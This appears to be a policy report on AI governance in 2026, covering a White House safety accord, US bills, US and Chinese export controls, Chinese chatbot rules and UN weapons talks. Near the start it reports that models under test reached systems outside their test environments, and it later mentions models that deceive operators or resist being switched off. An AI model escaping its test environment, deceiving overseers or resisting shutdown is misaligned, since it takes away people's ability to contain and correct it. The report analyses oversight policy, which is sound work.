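On the same day, six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI business. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models do not hack into systems or use them in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work, and so does an outside auditor. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

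Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models under test reached systems outside their test environments, so concern about models that break into computers had a basis in real events.

The Accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on some with the White House task force on AI, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

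| What each company promised | Due by |
|---|---|
| A team of its own that watches over model safety | End of December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| A public plan and schedule for its technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Minimum internal standards for these controls | End of January 2027 |
| A compliance review by the independent board committee (a goal, not a firm promise) | End of January 2027 |

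The Accord demands more of companies than Biden's order did, but its enforcement is weaker. The 2023 order required companies to hand over information but did not tell them how a model should behave. Under the Accord, controls must "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. But the agreement creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves. Each company sets its own minimum standards and hires its own auditor, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Companies outside the six, such as Microsoft and Amazon, have made no commitments under the Accord.

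Authority has also shifted toward security officials. In 2023 the reports went to the Commerce Department. The task force that now negotiates with the companies is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. This shift accompanied the adoption of a civilian label, "Super Intelligence", but the label did not cause it.

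### Bills in Congress

Only Congress can create federal duties that outlast a president. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By July the House had the first version of the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

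Two stronger proposals arrived at the start of December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a large change from the June draft.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
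|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Main object | Advanced models | The release of an advanced model | Advanced models, their developers and the pace of progress |
| Distinctive duties | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government evaluators inside companies; liability when a model harms others through unintended actions; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
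| Status in early December 2026 | Not passed | Introduced, not passed | Discussion draft |

The MONITOR Act would create the licence that Trump's June order disclaims, although Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the administration already does. As with export control, a company would need permission before acting, but the regulator would have to consider what the model can do, whereas an export official mainly considers who will receive a product.

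The SAFE AI draft does the most to address alignment. If a developer has to pay when its model's unintended behaviour harms a third party, the developer has a financial reason to find such behaviour first, including behaviour that no official thought to test for. Liability works less well for the worst cases, since no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, which is a good reason to combine it with evaluation before release.

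Not all developers want duties this strong. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that the bill might even make it legally harder than before to keep a dangerous model off the market.

None of the three proposals is likely to become law in its present form. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced, and Trump could veto whatever passes. Most measures in the SAFE AI draft would also start only after 18 months, so even if Congress adopted it early in 2027, developers would not have to comply with most of it until the second half of 2028.

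## US export controls on AI chips and model weights

Developers can decline most US government requests about AI models, but exporting a restricted AI chip to China without a licence is illegal. The Bureau of Industry and Security has treated the most powerful chips as dual-use goods since October 2022. It added the weights of the largest models to the same control list in January 2025, then removed them in November 2026 and extended the chip rules to foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

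### Chips on the control list

The first rule, of 7 October 2022, required a licence to export certain AI chips to China, along with computers containing them and some equipment for making them. The chips were classified under ECCN 3A090 and the computers under ECCN 4A090. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which recounts the earlier rules, gives mainly military reasons for them. Foreign armed forces and intelligence services would use advanced AI to make decisions faster, run autonomous military systems, and intercept or jam signals. China could also use the chips to design weapons of mass destruction and keep its citizens under surveillance. Yet the chips and computers were commercial products for data centres, so they fitted the dual-use list better than the munitions list.

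The 2022 entry covered a chip only if it both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the chips they replaced but had slower connections, so the entry did not cover them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this loophole by dropping the test of connection speed.

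The 2023 revision also covered Chinese buyers abroad. It required a licence to send the chips anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", which lists the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, writes of "placing AI chips on an arms embargo list", which is easy to misread because the list names countries and the chips remain dual-use goods.

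### How the rules measure a chip

The Bureau measures a chip's computing power by its *total processing performance* (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

A chip handles short numbers faster than long ones, so its speed alone would depend on which length the maker chose to quote. Multiplying by the length removes most of that difference. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and half as many on 16-bit numbers, and both give the same result:

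1,979 × 8 = 15,832

989.5 × 16 = 15,832

The calculation uses the "dense" speed, which leaves out a shortcut for skipping zeros that doubles the figure in some sales material.

A chip falls under 3A090.a, the stricter part of the entry, if its TPP is 4,800 or more. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls under 3A090.a if its "performance density", roughly its TPP divided by its area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. Without this second test, a maker could avoid the stricter controls by splitting one large chip into several small ones that together did the same work. The other part, 3A090.b, covers somewhat weaker chips and requires licences for fewer countries.

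TPP does not measure the speed of a chip's memory, which matters greatly when a model is running because the chip must keep fetching the weights. The Bureau placed separate controls on some advanced memory in December 2024, and its 2026 rule on sales to China also sets a limit on memory speed.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office. Until then, the Bureau had focused mostly on chips reaching China and a few other countries. Now it wanted to influence where anyone could train the most advanced models, so it required a licence to export 3A090.a chips to any destination and divided countries into three groups.

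Companies from 18 allied places, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could generally get the chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain rules. For Macau and the D:5 countries, the existing near-ban continued. Every other country had an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 49,900 H100s:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900

A separate exception covered small orders. Data centre operators that accepted strict security measures could apply for much larger quantities, and a government could double its country's allocation by giving Washington suitable assurances.

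#### Model weights as ECCN 4E091

The Diffusion Rule also put model weights under export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that a model's code produces nonsense without its weights, and that a single theft of the weights could give a terrorist group permanent access to all of the model's capabilities.

ECCN 4E091 covered the parameters, including the weights, of AI models trained with 10^26 or more operations. The count included later training, such as fine-tuning, but not data collection and preparation. Biden's 2023 order had used the same threshold to decide which companies had to file reports, while 4E091 required companies to ask for permission.

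The entry had three exclusions:

- models whose weights the developer had published
- published models that someone had trained further, up to a limit
- closed models trained with less compute than it would take to match the best published model on common benchmarks.

The limit on further training was 2 × 10^25 operations, or 25 per cent of the compute needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. If matching that model took 5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of that would be 1.25 × 10^25, so the fixed limit would apply. If a developer later published a model that took 4 × 10^26 operations to match, the limit would rise to 10^26, and closed models trained with less than 4 × 10^26 operations would no longer need a licence. Any company that published a model, including a Chinese one, could thus free many of its competitors' models from control.

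The Bureau planned a "presumption of denial" for most of the world, under which officials refuse a licence unless the applicant makes an unusually strong case. Companies from the United States and the 18 allied places could receive weights without a licence and keep them in any country except Macau and the D:5 countries.

To use this exception, exporters had to make sure that the recipient had adopted measures to keep the weights from being stolen or diverted. The measures came from three paragraphs of the security requirements for approved data centres, which a law-firm summary on JD Supra describes as baseline obligations. Companies had until 15 January 2026 to comply with those paragraphs, eight months after the deadline for the rest of the rule.

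The control also covered weights trained abroad if the developer had used advanced chips subject to US export rules, as nearly every large developer did. American cloud companies were warned to ask whether the weights would leave the country if a customer with a parent company outside the allied group wanted to train a model above the threshold. But the rule placed no new limits on using a model over the internet, so a company in Brazil could send any number of questions to an American model as long as the weights stayed on an approved server.

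The rule required a licence for closed weights, which developers already had strong commercial reasons to guard, but developers who published their weights needed no permission. The Bureau's reasons were that nobody was known to have published a model above the threshold, that open models were weaker than the best closed ones, and that small firms and safety researchers benefited from open models. It promised to keep monitoring the risks. This was a reasonable reading of the evidence in January 2025, and the history of encryption suggests that a licence requirement for published files would have been very hard to enforce. But the exemption let the company that had trained a dangerous model decide whether it would spread.

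### A rule on the books but not in force

In May 2025, when most of the Diffusion Rule's requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and American allies. The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, so ECCN 4E091 formally remained a classification, but no exporter had to act on it, and the security conditions for model weights never took effect.

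The announcement also weakened the older controls, because the Diffusion Rule had rewritten some of the clauses on chips and companies could not be sure after May 2025 which earlier duties still applied. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, this uncertainty created an opening for sales to Chinese companies' operations outside China. About a year later, the Commerce Department issued guidance saying it would enforce the licence requirement for such sales. The number of chips exported in the meantime was unknown, and data centres that already had them could keep using them and have them serviced.

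### Selling the H200 to China

On 15 January 2026, exactly a year after publishing the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security made it easier to sell AI chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule names Nvidia's H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 but has faster memory, and AMD's MI325X. Both are far above the TPP of 4,800 at which the strictest control begins, so they still need a licence, but officials may now grant one.

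To qualify for this review, an exporter must show or confirm that:

1. American customers will not have to wait longer for chips because of the sale
2. total sales of the chip to China and Macau, measured in TPP, will not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States
3. the chips will not go to military or intelligence users, or to weapons programmes
4. the buyer checks its own customers and keeps out forbidden users who might connect over the internet
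5. an independent American laboratory has tested samples from each shipment.

The volume limit is generous. If American customers had bought a million H200s, Chinese customers could buy half a million, whose combined TPP would be about 7.9 billion. That is ten times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a country such as Brazil over three years.

The rule covers only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants the same chips for a data centre in Norway still faces a presumption of denial, so it may find it easier to get a licence to use them in China.

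If the buyer rents out computing power, one condition requires the exporter to verify that the buyer and its cloud customers will not pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence application, unless the Bureau agrees. The buyer and its customers must also prevent military users from accessing any algorithm trained on the chips. Unlike 4E091, this condition has no training-compute threshold and no exception for published weights. It seems to still be in force after the deletion of 4E091, so American export rules still restrict some weights, but only through promises attached to the sale of hardware.

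### Renting chips abroad

Companies that cannot buy restricted chips can often rent access to them. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that the Bureau advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. A Chinese developer could therefore use thousands of restricted chips in another country without any of them entering China. Morales (2026) reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok, got access to more than 2,000 of these chips in a Norwegian data centre through a subsidiary in Singapore. ByteDance provided 73 per cent of the 2025 revenue of Nscale, the British company that rented out the chips.

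The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, was meant to end such arrangements. The Commerce Department issued the rule, but the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence", as the September order on terminology requires, but the term does not change what needs a licence.

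The new section 744.24 still controls the chip rather than declaring cloud computing an export, but whether a licence is needed depends on how a data centre will use the chip. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers restricted chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre, wherever it is, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from Macau or the D:5 countries. An operator that bought its chips to serve other customers also needs a licence if it later takes on Chinese customers, even if it had no part in the original export.

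#### What 12 million TPP means

For the H100, the threshold works out at about 758 chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre stays just under the limit with 757 H100s and passes it with 758. The newer B200 performs about 4,500 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 36,000:

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = 333.3

The limit therefore allows 333 B200s, which TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers* rounds to 330. ByteDance's 2,000 chips in Norway total 72 million TPP, six times the limit.

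A cluster of 758 H100s is small by the standards of frontier training. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, the speed assumed above for the EU's threshold, it would need about a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 H800s, with a total of about 32 million TPP. A developer could rent that cluster abroad today only from a data centre with a licence.

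The rule counts together "linked data centres" that share resources and work as a unit, so operators cannot avoid the limit simply by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether to separate the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest. Access through a middleman also counts towards the limit, for instance when a cloud reseller trains a model for a Chinese firm.

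#### Exceptions and deadlines

The Bureau exempted "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each customer, because it sees no comparable security threat in them. Software that generates text, images, video or code does not qualify. ByteDance could therefore rent any number of chips to select videos for TikTok's users, but the data centre would need a licence if ByteDance wanted to train a large video generator. Since the same chips can do both, the data centre's operator has to know what its customer is running. Few export rules depend this much on how a product is used after the sale.

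The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk of re-export. American companies with data centres in those countries are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule removes some of the ways chip factories could show that a chip made for a designer from a restricted country was not an AI chip.

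Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster finds some of the Bureau's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "significant but contestable". Nvidia has warned its customers that they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients, according to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026).

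The rule formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including the national allocations and ECCN 4E091. It kept the provision that extends American jurisdiction to advanced chips made abroad with American technology, wherever they are shipped.

### The duties and the missing test of behaviour

| Rule | Controlled object | Main duties | What companies or officials must check |
|---|---|---|---|
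| October 2022, revised October 2023 | AI chips and computers containing them | Licence for China, later also for other countries of concern and for Chinese companies anywhere | The chip's performance, its destination and the buyer's headquarters |
| January 2025, never enforced | The same chips worldwide, and weights of the largest closed models | Licences, national limits on chips, secure storage of weights | Training compute, strength compared with open models, the recipient's security |
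| January 2026 | Chips up to roughly the level of the H200 or MI325X, for users in China or Macau | Licence, limit on volume, customer checks, laboratory tests | The chip's performance and the buyer's customers |
| November 2026 | Chips in data centres that serve companies from China and other D:5 countries, and chips going to five more countries | Licence, checks on who owns each customer | How much computing power each group of customers gets, and whether they use it for recommender systems |

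These are all oversight duties, not alignment requirements. The laboratory tests of January 2026 come closest in form, since an independent expert must examine a product before it is sold. But the laboratory only confirms that the chip is no more powerful than the exporter stated. A model trained on the chip could deceive its users or help with a cyberattack without affecting the licence.

The Diffusion Rule mentioned model behaviour as a reason for control, since safeguards are easier to remove once a model's weights have leaked. The Bureau also hoped that slowing the spread of weights would give developers time to find better safeguards. Yet 4E091 did not require a model to have any safeguards. A developer whose closed model readily explained how to make nerve gas would have needed the same licence as one whose model refused. The US AI Safety Institute had a role in deciding whether a closed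 model was weaker than the best open one, but that decision compared the models' abilities, not their safeguards.

This division of labour may be sensible, because export officials know about customers and shipping routes, while other agencies are better at testing models. However, developers take part in those tests voluntarily.

### Do the controls slow military rivals?

Chip controls are strong because training frontier models takes chips in numbers that are hard to smuggle secretly and even harder to manufacture. High black-market prices suggest that the controls cause shortages, since Chinese firms would be unlikely to pay them if they could easily get enough chips legally. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips cost $2.8 million on the black market, and that supplies were running short both for companies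 renting abroad and for those buying permitted cards.

The same prices also make smuggling profitable. In 2025 the Bureau cited credible reports that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries. Johnson describes Megaspeed, which reportedly made $12 billion in chip deals with Nvidia and may have sent some of the chips to China. Rentals like ByteDance's should be judged separately, because until November 2026 the Bureau's advice allowed companies to provide computing power this way. They are evidence of a gap in the rules, which a new rule can close more easily than it can fix the weak enforcement that allows smuggling.

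Nvidia tried to limit rentals shortly before the government did. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* that the company told cloud companies abroad that at least 51 per cent of their revenue must come from outside China. This limit was much looser than the government's. Chinese customers paying for 49 per cent of the computing power in a data centre with 10,000 B200s would have about 176 million TPP, nearly 15 times the threshold in the November rule.

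Chinese progress is harder to interpret. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, which calculated as fast as the H100 and which Nvidia had designed to exploit the gap in the 2022 rule. V3 performed about as well as leading American models of its time, and critics took this as proof that the controls had failed. The case is better evidence about that gap than about the stricter rules that followed. It also shows that developers who are short of chips learn to use them more efficiently, which weakens any fixed limit over time.

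The military argument is also weaker because many of the uses that worried the Bureau in 2022, such as radar, jamming and autonomous vehicles, depend on fairly small models. An army could run the vehicle-finding model on a single chip and build a planning assistant from free open weights. Chip controls do much less to prevent these uses than to prevent a future military advantage that depends on training the largest models. For years the Bureau maintained that even small quantities of advanced chips could help a hostile army. If so, it is hard to justify selling China half a million H200s, or letting its companies rent hundreds of H100s without a licence.

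The January 2026 rule makes more sense if the US aim has changed from denying China AI chips to keeping a lead in computing power. The Bureau wrote that its conditions should ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". This aim can allow sales that a policy of denial would forbid. It may well be more realistic, and Nvidia certainly earns more under it. But China's army could still build better weapons than it has now with less computing power than the United States has.

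Exporters must confirm that the H200s will not go to military users, but this promise is difficult to keep once training is over. A Chinese developer that owns its chips and does not rent them out seems free to publish the weights of any model it trains on them, and the Chinese army can then download the model.

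## China: a growth technology at home, a restricted technology for export

The Chinese companies that the United States tries to keep from getting the best chips must also follow Chinese rules. Their government wants them to bring AI into the whole economy, and it requires them to test chatbots before public release. It has restricted the export of some AI technologies since 2020, and on 16 October 2026 it proposed adding 23 more to its list.

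### "AI Plus"

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines for "AI Plus", a policy to spread AI through six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The target is for the use of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. These figures are hard to interpret because it is unclear how much use would count.

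The "AI Plus" policy treats AI as a general-purpose technology. Most of its instructions are for officials, who have to find uses for AI and encourage others to copy them. For example, the industry ministry consulted until July 2026 on a list of model applications, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology closes consultation on list*. Developers gain customers from the "AI Plus" label, but it doesn't impose duties on them.

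China has no general AI law either. The national legislature included one in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. A new article in the Cybersecurity Law directs the state to support AI innovation and strengthen security supervision, but imposes no detailed obligations on companies.

### Tests for public AI services

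The duties come from narrower rules on recommendation algorithms (2021), "deep synthesis" such as deepfakes (2022) and generative AI (2023). The Carnegie Endowment (2023) identifies information control as a central goal of these rules.

The generative AI measures have applied since August 2023 to services for the public in mainland China. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must assess its security and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. A technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, published in February 2024 as a basis for these assessments, sets pass marks:

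- At least 90 per cent of the answers to a sample of 1,000 or more test questions must be acceptable. The questions cover 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and seriously inaccurate answers.
- The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of 300 or more questions that it should not answer.
- It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a similar sample of permissible questions. Some of these concern China's political system and history, so a developer cannot pass by making the chatbot avoid politics altogether.

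These are alignment requirements with numerical scores, which neither the EU's AI Act nor Biden's 2023 order contains. But they mostly test whether a model follows the state's content rules, so a model that deceived its operators or resisted being switched off could still pass.

*The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024) argues that the generative AI measures do little to protect the public but help the industry by signalling official support. The pass marks make the rules stricter than the paper suggests, although they probably protect the government more than users.

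Later rules give users more protection. Measures on humanlike AI, in force since 15 July 2026, cover services that imitate a person for sustained emotional interaction, but not customer-service bots or workplace assistants. They bar minors from virtual romantic relationships. They also add a very specific alignment requirement, that services remind users every two hours that they are not talking to a human. China Money Network's *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba switched off the custom agents in Doubao and Qwen rather than adapt them in time.

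Courts also distinguish software from machines. Yablonskaya (2026) explains in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that under an opinion from the Supreme People's Court, a provider of generative AI software is liable for harm only if it was at fault. According to the official commentary, providers should take more care as their systems become more autonomous. The standard is stricter for AI in a physical body, such as a robot.

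The generative AI measures do not apply to companies and research institutes that offer no generative AI services to the public in China. This exempts in-house tools and apparently also models that only foreigners can use. An army's internal system would be exempt for the same reason.

### The export catalogue

China controls technology exports through a catalogue first published in 2001. According to the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2025), nobody may export a "prohibited" technology, exporting a "restricted" one requires a licence, and companies can freely export any other technology once they register the contract. To export a restricted technology, a company must obtain a letter of intent before beginning substantive negotiations with a foreign buyer, then apply for the licence after signing a contract.

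This system is separate from China's controls on dual-use goods. When the ministry revised the catalogue in July 2025, it stated that dual-use technologies fall under export control instead (商务部, 2025). Listing an AI technology in the catalogue therefore makes it "restricted" but does not classify it as dual-use, even when the government's reasons concern national security.

China made its first substantial additions of AI to the catalogue on 28 August 2020, two weeks after President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. One new entry restricted technology for personalised recommendations based on data analysis. TikTok's algorithm fits that description, so ByteDance now needed Beijing's permission to sell it to an American buyer. When the two governments agreed on the outline of a TikTok deal in September 2025, a Chinese official said the deal included a licence to use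 the algorithm.

China regulates recommendation algorithms differently at home and for export. The 2021 domestic regulation requires companies to let users turn off personalised recommendations, while the export entry concerns only who gets the technology.

### The draft of October 2026

The Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The proposal would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the export of the other 26.

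Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) goes through the main AI entries in the annex. A large model would be restricted if it met any one of three conditions:

1. Its developer trained it with at least 10^26 operations.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
3. It ranks among the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The first threshold is the same as in Biden's order and the former US entry for model weights. The second brings in models that stay far below the first because they use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model with 2 trillion parameters used 50 billion at a time and trained on 30 trillion tokens, its training compute would be roughly:

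6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24

That is less than a tenth of the compute threshold, but the model would still need a licence. The third condition depends on competitors, so a developer could need a licence in March but not in June if rivals released better models in between.

The ministry does not name any models. The Chinese magazine article *No Escape: China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World* (Rong 荣, 2026) lists three above the limit of 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but reached the global top ten. The controls would apply to ERNIE 5.0, which is a closed model, but not to the published versions of the other models.

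The draft would also prohibit the export of models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive class in its data law, and then offered as a service. It would restrict the export of those trained on the less sensitive "important data". Agents made mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work would be prohibited from export if they performed well enough. The draft would also prohibit the export of AI technology that generates and alters malicious code, and would require a licence to export technology that helps find software vulnerabilities.

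### How a restricted model can leave China

A company can offer a model to foreigners in several ways, and the draft treats them very differently. The ministry's spokesperson set out most of the distinctions in CCTV News's *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on the Catalogue* (央视新闻, 2026):

| What the developer does | Treatment of a restricted model |
|---|---|
| Offers it through a website, an app or a programming interface | No licence |
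| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | No licence |
| Runs it on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Licence |
| Publishes it as open source | Automatic licence |
| Had already published it, or the technology is in published research | Outside the controls |

The officials' test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A customer in Brazil who sends questions to a server in Shanghai receives the model's answers but not its weights. The lightweight versions fit this test less well because their weights do leave China, although these models are presumably weaker.

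Oddly, a company needs an ordinary licence to install a closed model for one bank in Dubai, but only an automatic one to release the same model to the whole world as open source. The ministry promises to issue automatic licences almost as soon as a company files. The former American entry for weights also favoured publication, for which it required no licence.

### Registration before the final list

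The draft is not yet law, but since the day it appeared, companies have had to register on a ministry website before exporting any of the 40 technologies. This duty lasts until a revised catalogue takes effect. It applies when companies transfer ownership to a foreigner, license the technology for use abroad, or come under foreign ownership or control, and whenever the ministry asks them to register. They must also register exports already under way.

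The exporter gives details of itself and the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price. The exporter also decides for itself whether its technology is on the list. The form does not include safety test results. Registration is not a licence, and the announcement describes no approval step, so a company could apparently register and export even technology that the draft would prohibit. The ministry might still intervene under other laws.

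The duty soon applied to well-known developers. On 22 October an account affiliated with state television reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open releases and overseas licensing, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Foreigners had long used DeepSeek's models, so registering did not open a new market to the company.

Public consultation closed on 15 November. Token Runner found no amended draft or final catalogue on 28 October, and there was still no sign of one in early December.

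### Comparison with the US list

| Object | United States | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Licences for finished AI chips above set performance levels | Licences for designs of AI chips made at 14 nanometres or finer, and for advanced packaging technology; finished chips stay free |
| Clusters | Licences for chips in data centres that give Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP | Licences for technology used to connect and run more than 10,000 accelerator chips |
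| Large models | Closed weights trained with at least 10^26 operations, until the entry's deletion in November 2026 | Licences above any of the three thresholds |
| Agents | No entry of their own | Licences above set performance levels; a ban for certain government and defence agents |

The United States mostly controls hardware, while China would control the knowledge behind it. A Chinese firm could sell any number of finished chips abroad but would need permission to sell their designs. This suits a country that wants to sell its chips abroad without helping foreign competitors make them. Rong adds that a company would need a licence to plan a complete data centre with 10,000 chips for a customer in the Middle East.

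The entry for agents sets unusually detailed performance thresholds. An agent is restricted if it can break a task into at least 20 steps, plan them with 80 per cent accuracy and carry them out with 90 per cent success. It is also restricted if it can coordinate at least 60 agents, or choose correctly among 200 tools at least 90 per cent of the time. These thresholds describe behaviour, but they are not alignment requirements. An agent that fails at 15 per cent of its steps would not need a licence under the first test, so a developer can export a less reliable product more freely.

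None of the proposed entries sets a minimum safety standard. A developer could get a licence for a model that its customers cannot control, and a model that had passed every domestic content test would still need a licence if it was large enough.

### Why Beijing wants the controls

The ministry's first reason is that terrorists or other hostile groups could use malicious-code technology against power grids and defence systems. Its spokesperson said the controls should keep AI "under human control". AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, links this warning to Chinese concern about the hacking abilities of models such as Anthropic's Mythos. The ministry also called the revision routine and denied that it was aimed at any country.

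Concern about misuse explains the draft's entries on hacking well, but it explains the rest poorly. Terrorists have little use for chip blueprints, and the draft also restricts methods for making solar cells. Concern about misuse is also a reason to restrict the publication of model weights, since no one can recall them once they are published, yet the draft makes publication easy.

Keeping valuable technology in Chinese hands explains more of the list. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Global Times that the list would stop other countries from "cherry-picking" advanced technologies (*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026). The case of Manus, a Chinese AI agent, probably influenced the draft as well. The company behind it moved its headquarters and key staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and Meta agreed that December to buy it for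 at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities forbade the purchase in April 2026, and Manus became independent again in August. Under the new registration rule, a similar takeover would count as a technology export even if nobody sent any files abroad.

Rong connects the draft with a separate regulation on outbound investment that took effect in July. In Rong's reading, the regulation limits where AI companies can move their people and shares, and the catalogue identifies the technologies that must not leave with them. The draft would also grant automatic licences for open-source models, which suggests that Beijing wants foreigners to use Chinese models while Chinese companies keep the know-how to build the next ones. Reuters reported in July that officials had discussed limiting foreigners' access to the most advanced models, but the October draft did not go that far.

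Rong also calls the list a bargaining chip in talks on international AI governance. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, thinks it shows how fragile the trade truce with the United States is and expects that Washington may retaliate, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). The ministry has also promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. This promise gives other governments a practical reason to join.

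## The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Export licences determine who may receive AI technology but have little effect on how armies use it in battle. States have discussed that use in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on a working definition of autonomous weapons and a list of possible rules. In November the parties met to decide whether to negotiate a treaty, but opposition from Russia and the United States prevented negotiations.

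### AI as part of a weapon

The CCW is a framework, and its five protocols contain the rules on particular weapons: fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A technology therefore comes under the convention only as a weapon or part of one. The experts' mandate concerned "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". This includes software that guides a missile to a target, but not a model that plans an army's food supplies.

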